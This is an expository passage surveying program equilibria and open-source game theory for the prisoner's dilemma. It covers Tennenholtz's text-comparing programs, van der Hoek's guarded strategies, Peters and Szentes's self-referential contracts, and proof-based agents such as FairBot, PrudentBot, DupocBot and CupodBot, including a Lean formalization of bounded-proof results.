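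*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that PRISM-games constructs the whole game before solving it, so memory limits how large a system it can handle. The probabilities in the model can also be wrong. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) therefore defines a robust equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating under any of the probabilities considered possible. It relates robust equilibria to ordinary equilibria of a larger game that includes an adversary.

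Discounted payoffs, the usual choice for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, are harder to verify in general. Brice studies the problem of deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's discounted payoff lies within given limits. He proves that this is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which is to decide whether some infinite sequence made up of two given numbers has exactly a given discounted sum. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can always do this. Brice gives a procedure that eventually detects when no suitable equilibrium exists, but it may run forever when one does. The condition δ ≥ 1/2 for grim trigger can be derived in one line of algebra, but there may be no general algorithm that settles such questions for every game with discounted payoffs.

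## Programs that condition on each other's choices

A trigger strategy needs a later round to carry out its threat. A single-round game has no later round, so the condition has to be part of the choice itself. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, made this possible by replacing the two prisoners with computer programs that each receive the other's text as input. According to van der Hoek and colleagues, he wrote a BASIC program that prints "Same Program" when its input is a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise.

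### Comparing program texts

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built a general theory on this idea. Each agent submits a program to a shared computer, which runs all the programs in parallel. Tennenholtz's language lets a program store a value, test two items for equality, and use DO(x, y) to cooperate with probability x and defect with probability y. It has no loops, so every program halts. If P1 and P2 are the texts of the two submitted programs, the program for the prisoner's dilemma is

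IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0) ELSE DO(0, 1).

Two copies of this program form a program equilibrium. The texts match, so both agents cooperate and get 3. If agent 2 submits any other text, the test in agent 1's program fails and agent 1 defects, so agent 2 gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, and the same argument applies to agent 1. Unlike grim trigger, the program doesn't require the agents to be patient, because it punishes a deviation in the same round. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so cooperation is not guaranteed.

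Tennenholtz's folk theorem extends the result to any number of agents. An agent's *threat point* is the lowest payoff the others can force on it, given that they may randomize and it makes its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. According to the theorem, a program equilibrium can produce a combination of payoffs exactly when the agents can reach it by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomizing, and it gives each agent at least its threat point.

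The program in the proof contains a list of punishments. It compares each agent's text with its own. If agent i's text differs, the program helps hold i to its threat point. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. The keyword MY INDEX gives the index of the agent the program is acting for, so identical texts can prescribe different actions. For example, the agreed outcome may have agent 1 defect with probability 1/4 while agent 2 always cooperates. The expected payoffs are 3.5 and 2.25, the same as the averages in the repeated game when one agent defects every fourth round. The outcome with payoffs 5 and 0 is impossible in equilibrium, because agent 2 could get at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects.

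Agents that randomize their actions independently cannot reach some attractive agreements. Suppose two agents want to meet at one of two places, with payoffs of 2 and 1 at the first, 1 and 2 at the second, and 0 each if they miss each other. A shared coin toss would give each agent 1.5 on average, but two separate coins would often send them to different places. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed in 2010 that two agents can solve this problem by randomizing over their commitments instead of their actions. In this game, each agent could randomly submit one of two versions of a program, labelled 0 and 1. The programs read both labels and go to the first place if the labels match and to the second if they differ, so neither agent can bias the result by favouring one label.

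### One added space

Suppose the programmer of agent 2 adds a space to the agreed text. The program still computes the same thing, but P1 = P2 is now false, so both programs defect and each agent gets 1 instead of 3. The same happens if two programmers write the same rule independently and choose different variable names. The agents must therefore agree on an exact text in advance, and by the folk theorem, there are many to choose from.

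Howard raised the more basic objection that two players with the same program are arguably one individual, so no real prisoner's dilemma takes place. Nakayama relaxed the requirement that the programs be identical by using a "kinship-recognizing" program, which also cooperates with programs similar to itself. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) points out that Tennenholtz's proof depends on comparing program texts, and studies programs that simulate each other instead.

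### Guards about what the others do

Van der Hoek and colleagues use conditions on behaviour instead of comparing texts. They write each strategy as a decision tree with finitely many rounds. At every branching point, the agent has two possible next actions. One edge is labelled with a condition, the *guard*, and the other with "else", which means that the guard is false.

A guard has two layers. The inner layer is a temporal formula about one agent's actions, built from do(a), "not", "or", "next", "previous", "eventually" (now or later) and "once" (now or earlier). The outer layer attaches such a formula to an agent, as in (j : φ), and may combine several of these statements with "not" and "or". An agent evaluates a guard just before it moves, so do(C) refers to the round that has just ended and "next do(C)" to the round about to be played. Here are four strategies for an agent whose opponent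 is j:

| Strategy | Guard |
|---|---|
| Cooperate if the other does | Cooperate if (j : next do(C)) |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate if this is the first round or (j : do(C)) |
| Grim trigger | Defect if (j : once do(D)) |
| Unforgiving-ever | Defect if (j : once do(D)) or (j : eventually do(D)) |

Ramanujam and Simon's tests can refer only to the present and the past, but these guards can also refer to the future and to the agent's own actions.

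An *encounter* consists of one tree for each agent, all of the same depth. An outcome of the encounter consists of one path through each tree, and is *coherent* if the guard on every edge along these paths is true. In a coherent outcome of a single-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates if and only if its guard for cooperating is true.

The table covers all four outcomes when agent 1's rule is to cooperate if agent 2 does. Each cell lists the agents that break their own rule, so an outcome is coherent if its cell lists none.

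| Agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 2 cooperates if agent 1 does | Agent 2 cooperates if agent 1 does not | Agent 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | Nobody | Agent 2 | Agent 2 |
| C, D | Both | Agent 1 | Agent 1 |
| D, C | Both | Agent 1 | Both |
| D, D | Nobody | Agent 2 | Nobody |

The three pairings have two, zero and one coherent outcomes, respectively. Agent 1 never cooperates with a defector in a coherent outcome, so it cannot receive the payoff of 0. The results stay the same if agent 2 writes its guard differently, for instance as "not (agent 1 will not cooperate)", or adds a space.

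However, two copies of the conditional cooperator no longer guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is also coherent. Coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, so it doesn't favor either outcome. If something outside the strategies always selected mutual cooperation, the pair would be an equilibrium, because a conditional cooperator never cooperates with an agent that defects. If mutual defection were selected instead, either agent could raise its payoff from 1 to 3 by switching to unconditional cooperation, which would make mutual cooperation the only coherent outcome. But the other agent could then defect and get 5.

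A guard can also refer to the agent's own actions. An agent that cooperates if and only if it defects has no coherent outcome against any opponent. When two agents each cooperate if and only if they themselves cooperate, all four outcomes are coherent, because either action is consistent with an agent's rule.

With many agents, coherence can leave only a few stable voting patterns. Suppose three of five agents vote yes if and only if a majority does, and the other two vote yes if and only if everyone does. The coherent outcomes are a unanimous yes, a unanimous no, and a split in which only the first three vote yes.

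Over several rounds, conditions about the future can become self-fulfilling. If agent 1 plays grim trigger and agent 2 plays unforgiving-ever for two rounds, it is coherent for both to cooperate throughout. It is also coherent for agent 2 to defect in the first round because agent 1 will defect in the second, and for agent 1 to defect in the second round because agent 2 defected in the first. Neither would have defected against an agent that always cooperated.

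### When exactly one outcome is coherent

Van der Hoek and colleagues find such circles by drawing a dependency graph. Each node is a decision point, made up of an agent and a round. An arrow leads from one decision to another if the second's guard depends on the first, directly or through other guards. In the example above, agent 2's first decision depends on agent 1's second decision, which depends on agent 2's first.

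If the graph has no cycle, the encounter has exactly one coherent outcome, and the proof gives a way to compute it. Some decisions depend on no others, so their guards can be evaluated immediately. The resulting actions determine the guards that depend only on them, and so on until every action is determined. Strategies whose guards refer only to past actions never create a cycle, so tit-for-tat against grim trigger always has exactly one coherent outcome.

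The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If agent 1 cooperates exactly when agent 2 does, and agent 2's guard is "agent 1 cooperates or agent 1 defects", the graph has a cycle. But agent 2's guard is always true, so mutual cooperation is the only coherent outcome.

For encounters with cycles, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a given outcome is coherent. Deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, because propositional satisfiability reduces to it. In the hardness proof, each variable becomes an agent that can coherently choose either true or false. Another agent, z, can do α or nothing, and its guard makes it do nothing exactly when the formula is false and z does α. If the formula is false, the guard requires z to do nothing if it does α and to do α if it does nothing, so neither action is coherent. If the formula is true, only α is coherent. The encounter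 therefore has one coherent outcome for each assignment that makes the formula true. Counting coherent outcomes is thus as hard as counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete.

The number of outcomes can grow quickly even when one is easy to find. If two agents follow "cooperate if the other does" in each of ten rounds, each round can independently end in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so there are 1,024 coherent outcomes.

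### Supported models

Van der Hoek and colleagues also translate encounters into logic programs, which are sets of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this fact". Each guarded edge becomes a rule whose conclusion is the agent's next action. For a single round with two conditional cooperators, the rules are, in simplified form:

- If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 cooperates. Otherwise agent 1 defects.
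- If agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 cooperates. Otherwise agent 2 defects.

A *supported model* is a set of facts that obeys all the rules and in which every fact is the conclusion of some rule whose conditions hold. The coherent outcomes of an encounter correspond exactly to the supported models of its logic program. Here, mutual cooperation is supported because each agent's cooperation is the reason for the other's, and mutual defection is supported in the same way.

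Many logic programmers prefer answer-set semantics, which accepts a fact only if the rules make it necessary. Under van der Hoek and colleagues' version, all four possible actions remain undefined, because every reason for either agent to cooperate or defect is circular. Adding a rule that each agent must take exactly one action restores the correspondence with coherent outcomes. The two semantics differ on whether circular support is sufficient, which matters here because cooperation between two conditional cooperators has only circular support.

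### Making an equilibrium out of conditional strategies

Coherence leaves open what agents receive when no outcome or several outcomes fit their rules. Bastianello and Ismail's convention fills this gap by giving the agents the consistent outcome that is best for everyone, if there is one, and the worst payoff in the game otherwise. Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma has four conditional strategies, and the convention gives every pair a definite result:

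| | Always C | Always D | Copy | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Always D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Copy | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Opposite | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in these strategies: both agents copy and get 3 each, or both always defect and get 1 each. "Always C" against "Copy" also yields 3 for each agent, but it is not an equilibrium because the copying agent could switch to "Always D" and get 5.

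Bastianello and Ismail prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium in which no agent randomizes. To construct one, agent 1 adopts the best reply to every combination of the others' actions. Agent 2 then picks the best action given how agent 1 will reply, agent 3 picks the best action given how both will respond, and so on. In the matching game, b could copy a while a chooses heads. Agent b always wins, and a cannot do better, because choosing "opposite" leaves no consistent outcome and gives agent a the worst payoff. Agent b could not carry out "copy" as an ordinary strategy, since both agents moved at once, but here the computer or third party that reads the rules carries it out for b.

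An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The equilibrium from this construction may not be Pareto optimal, but games with two or three agents always have a conditional strategy equilibrium that is. For three agents, the proof starts from a Pareto optimal outcome that gives one agent its highest payoff in the game, then arranges the strategies so that neither of the other two can create a new consistent outcome by deviating alone.

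With four or more agents, the convention supports every outcome, so Bastianello and Ismail add a stricter test. In a *strong* conditional equilibrium, no group of agents can all benefit by deviating together. Some three-agent games have no such equilibrium, but one always exists if some outcome gives at least two agents their highest payoffs in the game, because those two have no reason to join a deviation and can block everyone else's.

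Bastianello and Ismail also consider a milder convention, which averages the payoffs of all consistent outcomes when none is best for everyone. If no outcome is consistent, it averages over those that fit at least one agent's rule. Every two-agent game still has an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the convention changes only the three cells of the table where both agents get 0. "Copy" against "Opposite" has no consistent outcome, but all four outcomes fit one agent's rule, so each agent gets the average of 3, 0, 5 and 1, which is 2.25. Two agents that both play "Opposite" have two consistent outcomes, in which one agent gets 5 and the other 0, so each gets 2.5. The equilibria stay the same. Two copying agents still get 3, because mutual cooperation is the better of their two consistent outcomes for both, and neither gains by switching.

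The size of conditional strategies is a practical problem. Each one is a table with one row for every combination of the other agents' actions. With ten agents and two actions each, the table has 512 rows, and an agent has 2⁵¹² such tables to choose from.

### Contracts that refer to each other by number

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) removes the ambiguity by making contracts depend on other contracts instead of on actions. Its opening example is Pennsylvania's income tax, which exempts residents of any state that has a "reciprocal" agreement. If the other state promised to exempt Pennsylvanians unconditionally, the arrangement would be unstable, because Pennsylvania could tax that state's residents without losing anything. Both states need a law of the form "exempt residents of any state with a reciprocal law", which defines "reciprocal" in terms of itself.

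Peters and Szentes make this definition precise using Gödel codes, which assign a different whole number to every text in a formal language. A contract is a rule that takes the code of the other agent's contract and returns an action. Any two contracts determine exactly one pair of actions, because both texts are fixed before either rule is applied.

The contract "cooperate if the other contract's code is n" would have to contain its own code as n to recognize a copy of itself. But changing n changes the text and therefore the code, so simply trying numbers is not a reliable way to find a match. Peters and Szentes get around this with a template that has a blank, x:

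1. Let T be the template "cooperate if the other contract's code equals the code of the text you get by filling in the template numbered x with x itself; otherwise defect".
2. T is a text, so it has a code. Suppose the code is 57.
3. Fill in the blank in T with 57, and call the resulting contract R.
4. R tells the agent to take template 57, fill it in with 57, and compare the code of the result with the code of the other contract. Template 57 is T, and filling it in with 57 gives R.

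R therefore prescribes cooperation if and only if the other contract is R, even though it contains the number 57 instead of its own code. Tennenholtz's language achieves the same effect with the keyword MY PROGRAM, which refers to a program's own text. The template method also works for contracts that differ from each other, such as when one state grants a full exemption in return for a partial one.

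Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem for games in which every agent knows everyone's payoffs. A contract may permit several actions, and the agent then chooses among them after seeing all the contracts. A combination of actions can arise in an equilibrium without randomization exactly when it gives every agent at least its *minmax* payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that agent using non-random actions. No agent has to accept less, because it can offer a contract that permits all its actions and then choose the best reply to the others.

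Peters and Szentes object that Tennenholtz's theorem does not rule out program equilibria in which some agent gets less than this kind of minimum. Such equilibria cannot occur in Tennenholtz's own small language, because its programs can test only whether texts are equal and so treat all unfamiliar texts alike. An agent can therefore submit an unfamiliar program that plays the best reply to the others' fixed response, which guarantees it at least its threat point. A richer language, in which programs can adjust a punishment to the details of the deviating program, would need a separate argument.

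When agents have private information, contracts support fewer outcomes than a central mechanism designer who collects the agents' information and assigns their actions. An agent's contract may depend on what the agent knows and so reveal it, and a deviating agent's contract can respond to what the others reveal. Celik and Peters note in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that several other papers avoid an infinite regress of conditions by restricting which contracts agents may use. Peters and Szentes instead allow every contract that a finite formula of arithmetic can define.

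This class includes rules that no computer can carry out. For example, an agent may offer to cooperate if the other contract describes the same function as a given one, even if their text differs. An added space would not affect this condition, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether the condition holds. The contracts in the proof of the folk theorem are computable, but they compare exact codes, so an added space makes them fail, as it does Tennenholtz's program. An agent that has to execute its own condition needs a computable test that is less strict than identical text, such as a search for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

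## Programs that act on proofs about each other

A program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate doesn't depend on how the opponent's code is written, because the proof is about what the opponent does. The search also either succeeds or fails, which avoids the ambiguity of van der Hoek and colleagues' guards.

### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that read each other's source code and play a single round. The simplest of their proof-based programs is FairBot:

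Cooperate if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise defect.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every text has a code number, as in the contracts of Peters and Szentes, so PA can express claims about programs.

FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, and that proof is correct if PA proves only true statements. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, which always defects, but cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

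FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is much less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to create an endless regress that leaves both without a proof.

### Löb's theorem

Provability logic adds an operator □ to ordinary propositional logic, where □φ means "PA proves φ". It has three basic rules:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
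2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

In Peano arithmetic (PA), the formula □φ → φ means "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves this formula only for statements φ that it also proves. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove the formula for all statements.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. Peters and Szentes's template method can produce such sentences.

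1. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, and by the third rule it also proves □ψ, so it proves φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, PA proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 1 gives □ψ → φ.
3. The formula in step 2 is equivalent to ψ. PA has therefore proved ψ, and by the first rule it proves □ψ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give φ.

For two FairBots written by different people, let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

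1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each part, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Steps 1 and 2 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev discovered this result, and Barasz and colleagues published his proof with permission. Mutual defection doesn't arise in the same way because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The pair is also a program equilibrium, since switching to a program that defects against FairBot lowers an agent's payoff from 3 to 1.

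### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 against CooperateBot when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, because many things in the world behave like unconditional cooperators. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

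- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition needs this axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

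| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against the others. But no such program is best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program, including sensible ones. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot.

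### Computing outcomes level by level

FairBot and PrudentBot are *modal agents*. A modal agent's rule is a formula of provability logic in which every statement about the opponent's action is inside a □. These statements can be about how the opponent acts towards the agent itself or towards a simpler modal agent such as DefectBot. A program that compares program texts is not a modal agent, because it can act differently towards two programs that behave identically.

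Two modal agents always have exactly one coherent outcome, whereas the guards of van der Hoek and colleagues may have several or none. An algorithm can find this outcome by evaluating the agents' rules at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □φ is true if φ is true at all *lower* levels, and "and", "or" and "not" work as usual, so each level depends only on levels already computed. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values give the agents' actual actions.

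Level 0 has no lower levels, so every formula □φ is true there, including "PA proves that 0 = 1". Level 0 represents the hypothetical case in which PA is inconsistent.

Let F mean "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The rule is F ↔ □F. At level 0, □F is true, so F is true. At level 1, F is true at the only lower level, so □F is true and F is true again. The same reasoning applies at every later level, so FairBot cooperates with itself.

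For FairBot against DefectBot, the rule is F ↔ □(DefectBot cooperates). At level 0, F is true because every □ formula is true there. "DefectBot cooperates" is false at level 0, so F is false at level 1 and every later level, and FairBot therefore defects.

| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | True | True | True | True |
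| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | True | False | False | False |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | True | True | False | False |

PA proves a statement of this kind if it is true at every level, and PA+1 proves it if it is true from level 1 on. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is false at level 0 and true at every later level, so PA+1 proves it and PA doesn't. The same is true of "PrudentBot defects against DefectBot". So PrudentBot would defect against a copy of itself if it used PA for both conditions.

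The calculation also shows why PrudentBot's definition has to refer to a third program. When PA can prove that FairBot cooperates with an agent, FairBot's action towards that agent is provably the same as CooperateBot's. A modal agent whose action depends only on the opponent's action towards it therefore cooperates with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot.

### Proofs of limited length

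No algorithm can decide whether PA proves an arbitrary sentence, so FairBot as defined above cannot be run. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, has FairBot check every possible proof of up to k characters and defect if none proves that its opponent cooperates. This search always ends, but Löb's theorem no longer applies directly, because its derivation does not account for the length of proofs.

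Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Critch's version of the theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that the limit f(k) grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove that such a proof exists in at most E(n) characters. E measures the proof length that the third rule of provability logic requires when proof lengths are counted.

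The logarithm appears because the proof is one general argument of fixed length into which the system inserts the value of k, not a chain of "I can prove that you can prove that I can prove". Writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits, so even 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333. Critch expects E to be roughly linear for well-designed systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

For FairBot, f(k) = k, which is far more than enough, so FairBot with a sufficiently large limit cooperates with its copy. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBot would do against its copy, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

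### DupocBot and CupodBot

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares bounded FairBot, which it calls DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), the same program with cooperation and defection swapped. Later work calls them DupocBot and CupodBot.

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent defects. It therefore never exploits an opponent that cooperates. Its protection against opponents that defect depends on k. If k is ten, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot because no proof is that short, but if k is a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

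When playing a copy of itself, each program does the opposite of what its name suggests. DupocBot cooperates, as Critch's theorem implies. CupodBot defects because a proof that it defects would make it defect, and the same theorem implies that such a proof exists for large k.

Critch and colleagues listed the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot as an open problem. DupocBot cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects, since its proof that CupodBot cooperates would then be false. This leaves three possible outcomes. Löb's theorem doesn't determine which one occurs, because CupodBot cooperates only when its search fails, and DupocBot would have to prove that failure.

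### Exchanging the two actions

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem with a symmetry argument. Exchanging C and D everywhere in DupocBot's text turns it into CupodBot. This exchange guarantees opposite behaviour only if the proof system treats the two actions alike. A system that codes C as 0 and D as 1 does not, because arithmetic has different rules for 0 and 1.

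The researchers therefore specify a system, S, that doesn't settle which action has which code. S adds two symbols to PA, c_C and c_D, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1:

(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0).

S also includes the axiom with the two symbols exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then has four steps:

1. Exchanging c_C and c_D throughout a proof yields another valid proof of the same length. The axioms of PA don't contain these symbols, the exchanged form of the new axiom is also an axiom, and the rules of logic don't depend on which symbol occurs.
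2. If one exchanges C and D in two programs, every proof search in the new programs succeeds exactly when the corresponding search in the old ones did. The new programs therefore play the opposite actions.
3. Suppose DupocBot plays a against CupodBot, which plays b. Exchanging the actions turns each program into the other. By step 2, CupodBot then plays the opposite of a against DupocBot, so b is the opposite of a.
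4. One program cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it must be the one that defects.

DupocBot therefore gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, for every limit k. Step 2 depends on how a sentence names a program. If the sentence contained the program's code as a plain number, the exchange would leave the number unchanged and the sentence would still be about the old program. S instead builds each name from c_C and c_D, so the name changes with the program. The result holds for S, but the argument doesn't carry over to a system that lacks the symmetry.

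Duclaux and colleagues also correct Critch and colleagues' expectation that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". A proof that DIMCID defects would show that the "if" part is false and the whole statement is therefore true, so DIMCID would find a proof of the statement and defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID then defects against everyone once its limit is large enough.

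### What Lean checks

Mistakes like this are a good reason to have a machine check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues formalized their theory in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. The work took two months and produced about 159,000 lines. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The kernel accepts only valid proofs, so nobody has to trust the agents.

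The kernel cannot check whether the definitions express what the researchers meant. A reader has to check ten of them, including the definitions of proof length and of what a program plays, and has to trust the existing logic library they build on. Lean also doesn't run DupocBot, because the search would take far too long, so the researchers prove what its result must be.

Over half of the code, about 96,000 lines, proves the bounded form of the third rule of provability logic. Critch and colleagues had assumed that E(n) grows linearly. Duclaux and colleagues prove only a polynomial bound of degree 16, which is enough because (log k)¹⁶ grows more slowly than k.

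The formalization covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself. It settles 69 of them, and the other 9 depend on an open question about proof length. In one of these 9, DupocBot plays CupodTrollBot, which defects only if it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's. DupocBot's text is different, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. DupocBot will also cooperate if it can prove that CupodTrollBot does, but that requires a proof of at most k symbols that another search with limit k fails.

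A true statement about what a program does may have no proof within the search limit. Suppose a program playing against its copy searches for a proof that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proved statement would be false, which soundness rules out. The search therefore fails and the program defects, so "This program defects" is true but has no proof within the limit.

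S can prove, for any given n, that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about n symbols. For the nine pairings, a sufficiently short proof of failure would settle this harder problem. Lean has checked that DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot if about n symbols are enough and defects if they aren't.

The same open question determines whether a bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copy. The original uses PA+1 to prove that a search in PA fails, but the bounded version has only S and one limit k for both conditions. It still exploits CooperateBot as intended. Barasz and colleagues had said that all their theorems would hold for bounded agents "with the right parameters". A single limit may not be right for PrudentBot, and the obvious remedy is a larger limit for the second search.

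### Knowing only part of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have incomplete information about their opponent. They use a library of eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate the opponent against test programs. One of these, TitForTatBot, does whatever the opponent would do against CooperateBot. Each program gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

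When every program can read the other's code, the game has equilibria in which mutual cooperation occurs with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each agent uses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. In simulations where programs with above-average payoffs become more common, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. These results assume that the proofs of failure don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation.

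In the main experiment, a program receives a probability for each of the eight programs instead of its opponent's code. The probabilities are higher for programs that resemble the actual opponent. In one version, programs resemble each other if they act alike against the library, and in the other if their code is similar. The program works out which of the eight it would cooperate with and cooperates if their total probability is at least α, its *caution*. Transparency t runs from 0, where the probabilities carry no information, to 1, where they identify the opponent.

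The table gives the lowest tested transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution α | Resemblance by actions | Resemblance by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and resemblance by actions, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle without settling. If proofs of failure do fit within the limit, there is no single threshold, but high transparency still leads to cooperation.

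These numbers depend heavily on how the programs use their information. Whenever t is above 0, the actual opponent has the highest of the eight probabilities, so a program that responded only to the most likely candidate would always identify it. The cautious voting rule prevents the programs from doing this. Voting also means that DupocBot can now be exploited, because it may cooperate based on programs it isn't facing.

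A more general theorem in the same paper assumes that each agent can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but plays any action the agent likes. Under this assumption, the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Information about a program therefore supports cooperation only if it reveals something about how the program will act in the actual game. Testing a program on sample inputs is not enough if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

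### Do differently built programs cooperate?

Programs written by different teams may have different search limits or decision rules. Critch (2016) proves cooperation for a class of programs that cooperate whenever a proof of the opponent's cooperation exists within their limit k plus an allowance G, which grows with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two such programs cooperate once their limits are large enough. If E is linear, an allowance of 7ℓ² characters for an opponent of ℓ characters satisfies this growth condition.

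Other programs find out what the opponent will do by running it. If two programs always simulate each other, neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by cooperating without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against FairBot and copies the opponent's action. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1, after 1/ε steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it.

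The more general version replaces copying with any rule for responding to the opponent's last move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* interprets this program as simulating a repeated game, where each simulation is a round and 1 − ε corresponds to the discount factor δ. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two ε-grounded FairBots are an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3, because with a larger ε an opponent could gain by defecting occasionally. This matches the condition δ ≥ 2/3 for tit-for-tat. Unlike FairBot, however, ε-grounded FairBot can be exploited, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

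Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that simulation and proof work together. FairBot against ε-grounded FairBot takes three steps:

1. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, because it either does so immediately or copies FairBot.
3. So if PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, and both programs cooperate.

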